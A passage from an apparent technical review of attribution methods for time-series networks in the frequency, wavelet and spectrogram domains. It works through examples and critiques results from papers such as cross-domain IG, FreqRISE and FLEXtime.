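IG as usually defined needs real inputs, but DFT coefficients are complex. Kechris and colleagues extend it in what they call cross-domain Integrated Gradients. Write each coordinate as zₖ = pₖ + iqₖ, and let the path run from the transformed baseline z′ = T(x′) at t = 0 to z at t = 1. The score of coordinate k is

IGₖ = ∫₀¹ [(∂g/∂pₖ)(dpₖ/dt) + (∂g/∂qₖ)(dqₖ/dt)] dt

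On a straight path, this is simply the IG score of the real part plus the IG score of the imaginary part. They also give a compact form,

IGₖ = 2 ∫₀¹ Re[(∂g/∂zₖ)(zₖ − z′ₖ)] dt

where ∂g/∂zₖ is defined as ½(∂g/∂pₖ − i ∂g/∂qₖ). The 2 in front cancels the ½.

Completeness follows in three steps:

1. The output of g is a real number, so we can treat g as an ordinary function of all the pₖ and qₖ.
2. By the chain rule, the rate at which g changes along the path is the sum over k of the expressions in square brackets in the first formula.
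3. Integrating that rate from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the total change, so the scores add up to g(z) − g(z′), which equals f(x) − f(x′).

The argument works for any smooth path between the two endpoints. The total is the same for every such path, but the individual scores can depend on which one is used.

With a linear transform, a straight path in frequency is also a straight path in time. The network therefore receives the same sequence of signals as in ordinary IG, and Kechris and colleagues show that the result matches a virtual inspection layer on top of the time map. The two methods should then get the same benchmark scores under the same setup. However, on AudioMNIST digits, Kechris and colleagues list a faithfulness score of 0.19 for their method over frequencies and 0.252 for IG with an inspection layer, where lower is better. On the male–female task, their method scores worse, at 0.446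 against 0.428. They took the inspection-layer scores from another paper, so the gaps probably come from differences in setup. Gaps of this size between other methods may have the same cause.

Nonlinear transforms change the integration path. The complex cepstrum, for example, takes the logarithm of the DFT before transforming back, so a straight path between two cepstra passes through signals that are not on ordinary IG's path. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, silence has no cepstrum, which makes the baseline harder to choose.

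### Heart rate, seizures and forecasts

The main test of cross-domain IG used KID-PPG, a network that estimates heart rate from an optical pulse sensor on the wrist. Movement adds other oscillations to the signal, and the network may follow these instead of the pulse. Unlike a time map, a frequency map can show which one it followed. In one recording with an error of 0.93 beats per minute, the frequency map highlighted the heart rate and its second harmonic. In another with an error of 26.78 beats per minute, it highlighted frequencies unrelated to the heart.

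Kechris and colleagues then deleted the highest-scoring features, or kept only those, and measured how much the estimate changed in beats per minute. The results are averages over 15 people.

| Intervention | Frequency IG | Time IG | Random frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete top 3% | 66.39 | 10.13 | 8.53 |
| Delete top 25% | 133.56 | 50.86 | 37.03 |
| Keep only top 3% | 37.98 | 94.58 | 123.71 |
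| Keep only top 25% | 20.08 | 57.27 | 100.39 |

Deleting 3% of the frequencies had more than six times the effect of deleting 3% of the time points. But much of this difference would arise even if both maps were equally faithful. A pulse has most of its energy at a few frequencies, so deleting those removes most of the signal, while 3% of the time points hold only a few percent of the energy. The comparison with random frequencies still shows that the map finds frequencies that matter. A stricter control would delete the strongest frequencies in the signal, without using the network to choose them.

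The advantage is also less uniform on other data. The comparisons below use the cumulative prediction difference, the one-by-one deletion measure from the TIMING paper. When deleted features were replaced with zeros, the Fourier version clearly beat TIMING on epilepsy recordings (0.144 against 0.060) but did worse on freezer data (0.252 against 0.409). On a dataset of body movements, it was slightly ahead with zeros (0.624 against 0.602) but far behind with averages (0.207 against 0.463).

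Explanations can also use components other than frequencies. For a network that detects epileptic seizures, Kechris and colleagues used independent component analysis, which separates the 19 channels of a brain recording into 19 statistically independent sources. In their example, the source containing most of the seizure activity, a pattern of spikes and waves at about 4.5 hertz, scored highest. Sources dominated by muscle activity scored almost zero. They then tested the first sample from each person's recordings that the network detected as a seizure. Deleting the highest-scoring source changed the seizure probability by 0.178 on average, compared with 0.008 for a random source. Keeping only the highest-scoring source changed it by 0.070, compared with 0.440 for a random one.

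The third case is TimesFM, a general-purpose forecasting model. Kechris and colleagues gave it an artificial series that combined an exponential trend with a repeating seasonal pattern, and separated the two before computing the scores. In their example, the absolute error rose from 0.2 to 2.14 when the model forecast further ahead. The share attributed to the trend was 21% off the true trend, while the seasonal share was only 5.1% off. They conclude that the model underweights the trend. This seems plausible, but it assumes that the model uses the past trend only to predict the future trend. If a model also used the trend to adjust the size of the seasonal swings, the two shares would not correspond to the two parts of the forecast.

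### Signals whose frequency content changes

A DFT covers the whole recording, so the attribution scores for its frequencies don't show when each frequency mattered. For example, the signal 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, −1, 1, −1 is silent at first and then oscillates as fast as the sampling allows. A network that splits the samples into consecutive, non-overlapping pairs and sums half the squared difference within each pair outputs 4 for this signal.

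The frequency map assigns a score of 2 to k = 4, 0.85 each to k = 3 and 5, and 0.15 each to k = 1 and 7. One short burst produces five scores because a burst that starts and stops contains more than one frequency. The scores would be identical if the burst came in the first half instead.

One solution is to transform short stretches of the signal separately. Vielhaben and colleagues also derived LRP for the short-time DFT, which underlies spectrograms. The inverse transform rebuilds the stretches and adds them together, dividing by the total window weight wherever they overlap. LRP passes relevance back through the same steps, so the total stays the same. For the relevance within each stretch to match the time map as well, the stretches must not overlap and must have sharp edges, which spread energy into neighbouring frequencies.

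Short stretches also make the frequencies harder to tell apart. In the four-target test with weak noise, the share of positive relevance on the right frequencies fell from 0.94 for the whole recording to 0.80 for stretches half as long, 0.67 for a quarter and 0.36 for a tenth. In the shortest stretches, the targets with 5 and 16 cycles complete only 0.5 and 1.6 cycles, and their DFTs overlap heavily.

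A wavelet transform uses short windows for high frequencies and long windows for low ones. It does this by stretching a short oscillation, called a wavelet, to different lengths and moving each version along the signal. The simplest version, the Haar transform, replaces each successive pair of samples (a, b) with a difference (a − b)/√2 and a sum (a + b)/√2. The differences describe the fastest changes at each position. The sums form a signal half as long, and the transform repeats the procedure on them to get the next slower scale.

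For the burst, the coefficients at the fastest scale are 0, 0, √2, √2, and those at every slower scale are zero. The IG scores are 0, 0, 2, 2, which show both how fast the oscillation is and which half of the recording it occupies. If the burst moves to the first half, the scores become 2, 2, 0, 0.

*One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) develops this into the Wavelet Attribution Method, which applies SmoothGrad or IG to the wavelet coefficients of sounds, images and three-dimensional scans. *MIX* (Tran, Doan and colleagues, 2025) combines explanations from several wavelet views of the same time series.

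The results on sound are mixed. On 400 environmental recordings, the two wavelet versions from Kasmi and colleagues had insertion scores of 0.436 and 0.449, well above the 0.267 of ordinary IG. But their deletion scores, where lower is better, were the worst of the six methods compared, at 0.260 and 0.252 against 0.047 for ordinary IG. Insertion minus deletion is higher for ordinary IG (0.220) than for the wavelet versions (0.176 and 0.197). The paper lists this difference as 0.264 for ordinary IG, which does not match its own two scores, but the ranking is the same.

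Kasmi and colleagues added white noise as strong as the signal to a recording of a crow. The network still recognised the crow, and the sound rebuilt from the most important coefficients was largely free of noise. This is consistent with the network not relying on the noise. However, keeping only the largest wavelet coefficients is a standard way to remove noise without any network, so the demonstration would be more convincing if it included a comparison with that simpler method.

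A further problem is that the standard wavelet transform is sensitive to shifts in the signal, because it keeps only every second value at each scale. The burst 1, −1, 1, −1 has two equal Haar coefficients at the fastest scale when it starts on an even sample. If it starts one sample later, it has three coefficients at that scale, not all the same size, and slower scales may also change. A wavelet map may therefore change in other ways besides moving with the signal, even if the network is perfectly invariant to shifts.

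### Dividing by samples near zero

DFT-LRP uses the ratio Rₙ/xₙ, which is undefined where the signal crosses zero. Vielhaben and colleagues set 0/0 to 0 and in practice add a small constant to the denominator. This can discard a large part of the explanation when two components cancel.

If both tones in the two-tone classifier have an amplitude of 1, then at sample 4 the first tone is −1 and the second is +1, so the sample and its time score are both zero. But the average gradient there is −8, so the first tone should receive (−1) × (−8) = 8 from this sample and the second should receive −8. Setting the ratio to zero loses both contributions, and the totals for the two tones become 8 and −8 instead of 16 and −16.

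Checking the sum will not reveal this error, because the components add up to zero at a zero sample and the contributions lost there always cancel. The small constant causes a separate problem if it is always positive. With a constant of 0.01 and a sample of −0.009, the denominator is 0.001, and the ratio is nine times too large and has the wrong sign. Giving the constant the same sign as the sample prevents this.

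IG and gradient times input can avoid the division because they compute the gradient directly. For these methods, it is better to pass the gradient through the inverse transform and then multiply by the frequency coefficients.

### What zero power means

A frequency map also needs a baseline, a value that represents a feature's absence. In *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that having a clear baseline is a major advantage of frequencies. No value clearly represents the absence of a pixel or sample, but setting a frequency's power to zero removes it and leaves the other frequencies unchanged. They conclude that deletion tests are better justified on frequencies than on pixels or samples.

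This is mathematically right, but removing a component does not always remove the information it carries. For example, a voice may have a fundamental of 200 hertz and harmonics at 400, 600 and 800. Without the fundamental, the combined harmonics still repeat every 40 samples, so a network that measures the period could give the same answer. The fundamental would then look unimportant in a deletion test, even though the network uses the 200-hertz rhythm. The altered voice may also be unlike anything in the training data, as a recording with deleted samples would be.

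A zero baseline also favours strong frequencies. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that this is why methods with a baseline highlight a dominant tone but miss a short distinctive shape, whose energy is spread thinly over many frequencies. In their experiments, the raw gradient, which has no baseline, showed both.

Other baselines can limit the explanation to particular components of the signal. Kechris and colleagues mention filtering those components out of the recording and using what is left as the baseline. For the wrist sensor, that could be the same recording without its movement frequencies. All other frequencies then equal their baseline values and score zero, and the scores of the movement frequencies add up to the change that movement caused in the estimate.

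### Clean maps from the wrong coordinates

With a zero baseline, a frequency that is absent from the signal always scores zero. So if the input is a pure tone, completeness requires the whole output to be attributed to that tone, whatever the network computes. A network that measures only loudness would get the same clean map as one that measures pitch.

For their hand-built classifier of 1- and 4-hertz tones, Kechris and colleagues prove that the cross-domain IG score at the tone's frequency equals the tone's amplitude times the filter's gain, divided by π, which is also the network's output. Comparing the scores for many tones reveals the filter, but so would comparing the outputs, and this weakens one of the arguments for cross-domain IG.

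Exactly periodic signals have a similar problem, because they contain only a mean, a fundamental and harmonics. On the heartbeat train 0, 1, 4, 1, 0, 0, each beat adds 6 to the peak detector's output. With mirror images combined, the frequency map divides this into 1.67 for the beat frequency, 3 for the second harmonic and 1.33 for the third, with zero everywhere else. The detector responds only to the shape of each beat and does not use the rhythm, yet the map highlights exactly the frequencies that an expert would look for.

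Kechris and colleagues acknowledge that if the chosen domain is a poor match, the method will produce clean-looking maps that may be misleading. Neither a completeness check nor a deletion test is sure to reveal the problem, because the beat frequency does contribute to the peaks and removing it does change the output.

*Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-based Health Monitoring* (2026) raises the more general objection that an ordinary attribution method still assigns scores to fixed positions after the transform, so the original problem remains, "just in a different space". For example, 200 hertz is the second harmonic of a voice with a 100 hertz fundamental, but it is the fundamental of a higher voice. If a network compares each harmonic with the speaker's own fundamental, it uses a relation between positions, which no single frequency score can express.

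## Masking frequencies and choosing between time and frequency

The methods in the last section compute frequency maps by passing gradients or relevance back through the network and an inverse transform. We can also treat the network as a black box by removing some frequencies from the signal, running the network again and seeing how the output changes. This requires no access to the weights, but it takes more runs of the network, and the altered signals may be unlike any in the training data.

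### Removing one band at a time

For the two-tone classifier, removing the first tone lowers the output from 12 to −4, and removing the second raises it from 12 to 16. The occlusion scores, 16 and −4, match the IG scores of the two tones because the two detectors do not interact. Like other deletion tests, occlusion can miss redundant evidence, such as a fundamental when its harmonics preserve the same rhythm.

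This simple form of occlusion needs one network call per band, plus one for the original signal. In *FREQuency ATTribution*, Mercier, Dengel and Ahmed (2025) build the FreqAtt framework on frequency occlusion. It first rates the frequencies, then either filters the signal or marks the relevant parts of the input. Mercier and colleagues report strong results across several metrics, especially when they run an ordinary attribution method on the filtered signal.

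Filtering the signal first makes a time map easier to read. If we keep only the first tone of the two-tone signal, the IG map becomes 4, 2, 0, 2, repeated once, with no negative scores. But these scores add up to 16, while the output for the original signal was 12, because the map is for the filtered signal, which lacks the evidence against the class.

### Random masks

Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024), in *FreqRISE*, remove many frequencies at once, in random combinations. The algorithm has four steps:

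1. Compute the DFT of the signal.
2. Draw a random mask that keeps each frequency with probability 1/2, and set the others to zero.
3. Transform back to time, run the network and record its output for the class of interest.
4. Repeat with many masks. The score of a frequency is the average output over the masks that kept it.

With J masks, the score is

Rₖ = (2/J) Σⱼ mⱼₖ f(x̂ⱼ)

where x̂ⱼ is the signal after mask j, and mⱼₖ is 1 if that mask keeps frequency k and 0 if it does not. The factor 2 appears because each frequency survives in about half the masks.

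The two-tone classifier outputs 12 with both tones, 16 with only the first, −4 with only the second and 0 with neither. FreqRISE therefore gives the first tone a score of (12 + 16)/2 = 14 and the second (12 − 4)/2 = 4. A frequency absent from the signal scores 6, the average of all four outputs, so it ranks above the second tone. The sign of a FreqRISE score is meaningful only after subtracting 6 from every score, which gives 8, −2 and 0, half the occlusion scores.

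The scores are also noisy. With 3,000 masks, the scores for the absent frequencies in this example would scatter around 6 with a standard deviation of about 0.24, and halving that deviation takes four times as many masks. Brüsch and colleagues used 3,000 masks per explanation for artificial signals and 10,000 for speech.

The artificial signals were mixtures of sine waves with four target frequencies, the same design as in the DFT-LRP tests. For each signal, Brüsch and colleagues took as many top-scoring frequencies as there were targets and counted how many were correct. The noise levels in the table apply only to the training data, since the test signals had no noise.

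| Method | Weak training noise | Strong training noise |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 99.1% | 52.4% |
| LRP | 99.1% | 63.8% |
| FreqRISE | 100% | 100% |

FreqRISE ranked the frequencies perfectly, but its maps were almost flat. Their entropy, which measures how widely the scores are spread across the frequencies, was 7.09, and a uniform map over the 1,281 frequencies would have 7.16. Brüsch and colleagues reduced it to 1.17 by setting all scores below the 99.7th percentile to zero. That leaves about four frequencies, which matches the number of possible targets, but on a real signal nobody knows in advance how many to keep.

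In a deletion test on spoken digits, where lower is better, FreqRISE scored 0.119, LRP 0.128 and IG 0.150. For telling male from female voices, the three methods were nearly tied, between 0.226 and 0.235. The test somewhat favours FreqRISE, because the test and FreqRISE's random masks both zero out frequencies. Randomly masking time points instead was clearly worse than IG on digits (0.207 against 0.121).

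### Learned masks

Most random masks are uninformative, so we can search for a good one instead. Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024), in *FLEXtime*, split the signal into frequency bands with a bank of filters and give each band a weight between 0 and 1. The masked signal is the weighted sum of the bands. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to minimise

−p log q + max(m̄ − r, 0)

Here p and q are the probabilities of the class for the original and masked signals, and m̄ is the average weight. The first term rewards masks that preserve the prediction. The second penalises keeping more than a fraction r of the bands, with r set to 0.05 or 0.10. Each explanation takes 1,000 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through the network.

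| Method | Network calls per explanation |
|---|---|
| Removing each of 32 bands in turn | 33 forward |
| IG with 50 steps | 50 forward and backward |
| FLEXtime | 1,000 forward and backward |
| FreqRISE | 3,000 or 10,000 forward |

A learned mask finds frequencies that are sufficient for the prediction, which may not be all the frequencies the network uses. If either of two harmonics is enough, the penalty favours dropping one, and which one is dropped may be arbitrary. In the two-tone example, dropping the second tone makes the mask smaller and raises the class's probability. The second tone therefore gets a weight of zero, the same as a frequency with no influence.

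To test the method, Brüsch and colleagues generated signals with energy in some of 32 frequency bands, four of which determined the class. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.94 for FreqRISE, 0.90 for FLEXtime and 0.62 for IG. IG had an average precision of 0.99 but a recall of only 0.09. Its recall was low partly because the correct answer was defined as whole bands, while IG concentrates on the strongest frequencies within them.

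On real recordings, they kept only the top 10% of frequencies and measured the average probability of the true class.

| Task | Random | IG | FreqRISE | FLEXtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female voice | 0.606 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.968 |
| Spoken digit | 0.207 | 0.604 | 0.858 | 0.907 |
| Sleep stage | 0.289 | 0.714 | 0.638 | 0.746 |
| Type of movement | 0.245 | 0.814 | 0.836 | 0.854 |
| Epileptic seizure | 0.819 | 0.937 | 0.933 | 0.928 |
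| Irregular heartbeat | 0.811 | 0.715 | 0.862 | 0.868 |

FLEXtime performs consistently well but clearly leads only on digits. The last two tasks are weak tests, since random frequencies already score above 0.8. Brüsch and colleagues also chose the number of filters, their length and r to maximise this score on validation data, which gave FLEXtime an advantage over methods without such tuning.

The maps for the sleep recordings can be compared with medical knowledge. For sleep stage N2, the average FLEXtime map peaked near 3 and 13 hertz, and the second peak matches sleep spindles, the 12–14 hertz bursts typical of that stage. The map for waking did not show the expected alpha rhythm at 8–13 hertz. Brüsch and colleagues suggest that electrode position may be responsible, because alpha waves are easiest to record at the back of the head and these recordings came from the front.

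### How removing a band changes the rest of the signal

Setting a DFT coefficient to zero subtracts an oscillation from the entire recording, including its silent parts. For example, removing the slowest oscillation (k = 1 and its mirror image) from a click of height 8 followed by seven zeros gives 6, −1.4, 0, 1.4, 2, 1.4, 0, −1.4, which has a wave where there was silence. If the output changes, the network may be responding to this new wave rather than to the loss of the old frequency.

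The FLEXtime paper demonstrates this on a recording of the spoken word "one". Keeping only 124–130 hertz by zeroing all other coefficients produced oscillations over roughly the first third of the recording. A filter with gradual edges, the kind FLEXtime uses, avoided them. However, gradual edges make neighbouring bands overlap, so the filter cannot separate two frequencies that are very close together.

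Many tones also fall between two DFT frequencies. In a one-second recording, the DFT frequencies are whole numbers of hertz. A steady tone at 200.5 hertz has about 41% of its energy in each of the coefficients at 200 and 201 hertz, and the rest is spread over others. Deleting the 200-hertz coefficient would leave most of the tone, so an occlusion test could underestimate the tone's importance.

Even a clean filter can produce a signal that does not occur in nature. If random masks keep each frequency independently with probability 1/2, a voice with four harmonics keeps all four in only one mask out of 16. FreqRISE's scores for such a voice would mostly reflect how the network handles voices with missing harmonics. For speech, Brüsch and colleagues drew the masks on a coarse grid of 200 points and interpolated, so neighbouring frequencies tend to be kept or removed together, but a mask can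 still keep one harmonic and remove a distant one.

The same problem affects the deletion tests used to compare methods. *Perturbation Effect* (Simic, Sabol and Veas) presents evidence that the most common deletion test is misleading for time series. We therefore also need tests in which the correct answer is known from the start.

### Tests with known answers

Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023), in *Post-Hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series*, generated signals whose class depended either on a local shape or on a property of the whole wave. They explained the classifiers with four methods:

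- IG.
- DeepLIFT, which passes back the differences between each neuron's activation and its activation on the baseline.
- Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from altered inputs.
- LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input.

The extended version, *What about the Latent Space?*, has ten experiments. In four of them, the class depends on whether the signal contains a shape lasting a fifth of the recording, placed at the beginning, middle, end or a random position. In the other six, the class depends on the frequency, phase or amplitude of the dominant sine wave, and the signal contains either one or ten sine waves.

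None of the four methods gave interpretable maps when the class depended on frequency, phase or amplitude. A highlighted segment was a useful sign of a distinctive shape, although the scores varied between experiments. Schröder and colleagues consider IG and DeepLIFT the best candidates for redesign, along with a form of attention built into the network. A different kind of explanation worked better in their examples. It shows the signal beside a similar one from the other class, which made differences in amplitude and phase visible.

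The networks themselves may have caused some of these failures. A recurrent network (LSTM) classified phase with only 52% accuracy, barely better than guessing, so no faithful map could have shown the phase. A convolutional network reached only 62% on the shapes. But every network exceeded 90% on frequency and amplitude, and the maps were still uninformative. As with the two-tone classifier, the problem may be the choice of domain rather than the calculated contributions.

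Later benchmarks mostly test whether a map finds a pattern at a known position. In the FreqShapes dataset, rising and falling segments determine the class. In example maps from *TimeX++* (2024), IG marks large areas, and Dynamask, which learns a mask over time points, often finds only one or two of the segments. The paper's own method, also called TimeX++, focuses on the peaks.

*ShapeX* (2025) reports that TimeX++ and its predecessor TimeX did much worse when the decisive pattern was no taller than the background wave, which suggests that they tend to mark outliers. The ShapeX method improved the area under the precision–recall curve by an average of 58% over the second-best method.

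*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides a software package that generates such tests, so researchers don't have to build their own. It adds a class-specific feature to a background signal, records the feature's position as the correct answer and measures how well a map matches that position.

This design suits local shapes better than periodic structure. A mask over time can mark every spike in a train but not the interval between them. If the decisive feature is a tone lasting the whole recording, the mask covers every sample, so 100% of any attribution map's relevance counts as correctly placed.

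We also can't tell what a network learned just from knowing how its data were made. Rezaei and colleagues added decoy frequencies that were unrelated to the class to some of their artificial signals, and DeepLIFT sometimes highlighted a decoy. They then fed the networks single sine waves of different frequencies and amplitudes. The convolutional networks could respond in the same way to a weak high-frequency wave and a strong low-frequency one, so a decoy of the right strength did influence the output. DeepLIFT had therefore correctly highlighted a frequency that affected the network, even though that frequency was unrelated to the class.

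### An uncertainty bound for two maps

Rezaei and colleagues made these signals to test an argument for showing maps in both domains. It starts from a theorem that Donoho and Stark published in 1989. If a nonzero signal of N samples has Nₜ nonzero samples and its DFT has N_f nonzero entries, then

Nₜ N_f ≥ N

For N = 64, a single click has one nonzero sample and 64 nonzero frequencies. A signal with a click every eight samples has eight of each. In both cases the product of the two counts is 64, the minimum possible, so no signal can have both fewer than eight nonzero samples and fewer than eight nonzero frequencies.

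The argument then runs as follows:

1. A signal and its DFT cannot both be more concentrated than the bound allows.
2. If a time map and a frequency map show the same feature, they should behave like a signal and its DFT.
3. If the two maps together are more concentrated than the bound allows, they therefore show different features.
4. In that case, a reader who sees only one map misses something.

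Real maps rarely contain exact zeros, so Rezaei and colleagues use a version of the theorem that tolerates small values:

Nₜ N_f ≥ N(1 − εₜ − ε_f)²

They scale each map so that its squared scores sum to 1, then select the Nₜ largest scores in the time map and the N_f largest in the frequency map. For each map, ε is the square root of the sum of the squared scores left out. They try every pair of Nₜ and N_f for which εₜ + ε_f is below 1, and a violation by any one pair is enough.

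The second premise is the weakest. An energy detector tuned to k = 1 outputs 64 when given the click of height 8. The time map assigns all of this to the click, because every other sample is zero. The frequency map assigns 32 to k = 1 and 32 to its mirror image, because the detector ignores all other frequencies. The time map has one nonzero score and the frequency map has two, and 1 × 2 is well below 8, so the maps violate the bound. But the network measures only the strength of one frequency. The time map reflects where the signal is nonzero, and the frequency map reflects what the detector responds to. A violation proves that the maps are not a transform pair, which is a good reason to show both, but it does not prove that the network uses two features.

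In the experiment, half the training signals contained only a decisive shape of 20 samples and the other half contained only a decisive frequency, so an accurate network had to learn both. The test signals contained one or both. The table shows, for each class, the share of test signals on which the DeepLIFT maps of two convolutional networks violated the bound.

| Signal contains | ResNet | InceptionTime |
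|---|---|---|
| Shape and frequency | 76%, 0% | 78%, 8% |
| Shape only | 0%, 0% | 42%, 44% |
| Frequency only | 2%, 0% | 6%, 2% |

The expected pattern appeared clearly for only one class on ResNet. InceptionTime produced many violations for signals with only a shape, and in some of them the frequency map highlighted a decoy. With a fully connected network, violations were rare even when both features were present. Rezaei and colleagues attribute this to the relative strength of the features: in one class, the network's average output was 0.80 for the shape alone and 2.95 for the frequency alone, so the frequency dominated both maps.

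Whether a map violates the bound also depends on the attribution method. The raw gradient never violated it on any dataset. LIME violated it on most signals, whatever they contained, because it selects only a few features and so produces a sparse map in either domain. Summing 100 LIME runs with different random seeds restored the full sine wave in one time map and removed the violation.

When the bound holds, we can't tell whether the maps match. They may show the same feature, or they may show two features but be too spread out to prove it. Rezaei and colleagues call such cases inconclusive. This is the usual result for the signals where periodicity matters most. On heart, pulse and breathing recordings, IG maps violated the bound at most 3% of the time for all five networks. Violations were far more common in some forecasting tasks, such as electricity demand, where they reached 95% with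 ResNet. In forecasts of pedestrian numbers and temperature, the time map could mark the most recent value while the frequency map marked a regular cycle.

One of the rare violations on medical signals occurred in a task to distinguish adults from newborns. The time map marked a short anomaly, while the frequency map marked k = 0, the mean of the recording. The two groups had considerably different means in the training data, and the network used this difference. Neither map marked the heart rate, which one might have expected to be the decisive feature.

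### Choosing the sparsest map

One proposal is to show only the sparser of the time and frequency maps. We can test this rule on a small network with 64 inputs that multiplies the signal by a template and adds up the products. The template is a cosine with a period of 8 samples plus a click of height 5.66, placed where the cosine is zero. We give the network the click alone, the cosine alone, or both. The click and the cosine each contribute 32 to the output when present.

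The table measures sparsity by entropy, with lower values meaning sparser maps. Mirror-image frequencies count as one.

| Signal | Output | Entropy, time map | Entropy, frequency map | Sparser map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 32 | 0 | 3.49 | Time |
| Tone | 32 | 3.81 | 0 | Frequency |
| Click and tone | 64 | 2.60 | 2.37 | Frequency |

The rule works for the click and for the tone. For the combined signal, it selects the frequency map, which has a score of 33 at the tone's frequency and no score above 1 anywhere else. The click supplies half the output but looks like background noise in this map. In the time map, the tone looks like background noise instead, because the score is 32 at the click and never above 1 elsewhere.

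The choice also depends on whether we count mirror-image frequencies separately. If we do, the entropy of the combined signal's frequency map rises to 3.05 and the rule selects the time map instead. The uncertainty test works better. It shows no violation for the click or the tone alone but a clear one for the combined signal, so it correctly leads us to use both maps.

Sparsity is an even poorer guide for comparing methods, because a method can produce a sparse map by leaving out important features. Brüsch and colleagues compared FLEXtime with FreqMask, a simpler version that learns a weight for each DFT frequency. On spoken digits, FreqMask's maps were much sparser, with an entropy of 3.94 against 6.07. But when the network received only the top 10% of frequencies, the average probability of the correct digit was 0.557 with FreqMask and 0.907 with FLEXtime.

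Brüsch and colleagues conclude in the FreqRISE paper that no existing method can identify the right domain for an explanation, and leave the choice to experts. *Time is Not Enough* (Chung, Jo and colleagues, 2024) avoids the choice by scoring time and frequency together. With separate maps, we can at least test what each one highlights. Removing either the click or the tone from the combined signal lowers the output from 64 to 32, so the two matter equally. But we need both maps to know there are two components to remove.

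## Attribution maps on spectrograms

A spectrogram has both a time axis and a frequency axis, so a single attribution map can cover both. Many audio networks already take spectrograms as input, and researchers can apply image attribution methods to these inputs unchanged. But how a periodic sound appears in a spectrogram depends on the window length, and the sign of an attribution score can depend on the loudness scale.

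### One pitch, two pictures

A 100-hertz pitch can consist of short pulses, one every 10 milliseconds. If we cut a recording of it into 5-millisecond stretches, every second stretch contains one pulse and the rest are silent. A single pulse is equally strong at all frequencies, so the spectrogram shows bright vertical stripes 10 milliseconds apart. If we use 40-millisecond stretches instead, each contains four pulses. The spectrogram's rows are then 25 hertz apart and only every fourth row has any energy, so we see horizontal lines 100 hertz apart, and every column is the same.

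With silence as the baseline, an integrated gradients (IG) map can only be nonzero where the spectrogram is nonzero. The map therefore has vertical stripes when the window is short and horizontal lines when it is long. A repetition every 10 milliseconds is not visible along the time axis of the map with lines, because it appears there as a 100 Hz spacing between the lines. The uncertainty bound from the last section means that no window can show both the stripes and the lines sharply.

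The two axes also behave differently. An object moved up in a photograph is still the same object, but moving spectrogram lines at 100, 200 and 300 hertz up by 50 hertz makes the sound repeat every 20 milliseconds instead of every 10. The lines, now at 150, 250 and 350 hertz, are still 100 hertz apart. Raising the pitch slightly would instead spread them out, to 110, 220 and 330 hertz.

As in other frequency maps, each of these lines gets its own score, which doesn't show whether the network uses them together. Let a and b be the magnitudes of the lines at 200 and 300 hertz, both equal to 1. One network computes ab, which requires both lines, and another computes (a² + b²)/2, which only adds up energy. Both output 1, and IG gives each line 1/2 in both networks. Occlusion would distinguish them, because removing one line reduces the output to 0 in the first network and 1/2 in the second. But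 with dozens of lines, removing them one at a time would not show which ones the network uses together.

### Zero decibels is not silence

Networks often receive spectrograms in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which every 20 decibels is a factor of ten in amplitude. Zero is a reference level, typically the loudest value, and quieter sounds have negative values. Suppose silence is at −80 decibels and the gradient is 0.1 for every bin (a single pixel of the spectrogram), so that making a bin louder always raises the output. IG multiplies this gradient by the distance from the baseline:

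| Baseline | Score of a bin at −20 dB | Score of a silent bin (−80 dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2 | −8 |
| Silence (−80 dB) | +6 | 0 |
| Average level (−50 dB) | +3 | −3 |

With a zero baseline, a sound that supports the class gets a negative score, and silence gets the largest score of all. The arithmetic is correct, but it compares the recording with one at full volume in every bin, which few readers would expect. The last row applies to networks whose inputs are shifted to have a mean of zero, so a zero baseline represents average loudness.

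The scale also changes IG's path from silence to the input. On a decibel scale with silence at −80, the halfway point to a bin at −20 decibels is −50, about 1/32 of the bin's amplitude. On a plain magnitude scale, it is half the amplitude, or −26 decibels. The two versions of IG therefore test the network on different sounds, even if both start from silence.

Plain magnitudes avoid the problem with the sign. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (Buck, Cosma and colleagues, 2026) uses them for machine sounds, with a baseline of zero to represent silence. Another solution is the logarithm of one plus the magnitude, which is zero for silence. *Listen to Interpret* (Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, 2022) uses this scale for the part of its method that splits a sound into components.

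### Leakage, overlap and missing phase

Most spectrograms use windows that fade in and out, but some energy still leaks into neighbouring rows. With the common Hann window, a tone that falls exactly on a row has two thirds of its energy there and a sixth in each neighbouring row, so the attribution map gives one oscillation three scores. In the 40-millisecond example, this spread leaves only one dark row between neighbouring harmonics.

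Spectrogram windows also overlap. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) explains a network whose 25-millisecond windows start every 10 milliseconds, so a click falls into two or three columns. An occlusion test that sets one of these columns to zero leaves the click in the others, producing a spectrogram that no real sound has.

One benefit of discarding the phase is that the scores no longer change sign within each cycle, as they can in a time map. This is because a steady tone has the same magnitude at any delay when the window holds several cycles. Any remaining negative scores reflect evidence against the class, the choice of baseline, or artifacts from pooling and strides.

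We need the missing phase to turn part of a spectrogram back into sound. Suppose a bird and a fan each have amplitude 1 in the same bin, with phases 90 degrees apart. Their mixture has amplitude 1.41 and a phase halfway between the two. Even if a mask restores the bird's amplitude to 1, reusing the mixture's phase leaves an error of 77% of that amplitude.

### Seismic tremor and a violin

Tectonic tremor is a faint rumbling that accompanies slow movement on a fault, and background noise easily hides it. In *Tremor Waveform Denoising and Automatic Location with Neural Network Interpretation*, Hulbert, Jolivet and colleagues (2020) trained a convolutional network to recognise tremor in five-minute spectrograms from single seismic stations. They then computed IG, kept only the regions with positive scores, and transformed these back into waveforms. Most of the positive relevance lay between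 2 and 7 hertz.

This procedure depends on the scores having the correct signs. In the decibel example, keeping only positive scores would preserve the bin at −20 decibels if the baseline were silence, but delete it if the baseline were zero. Dropping negative scores makes sense for finding tremor, but it also hides what pushed the network toward classifying a recording as noise.

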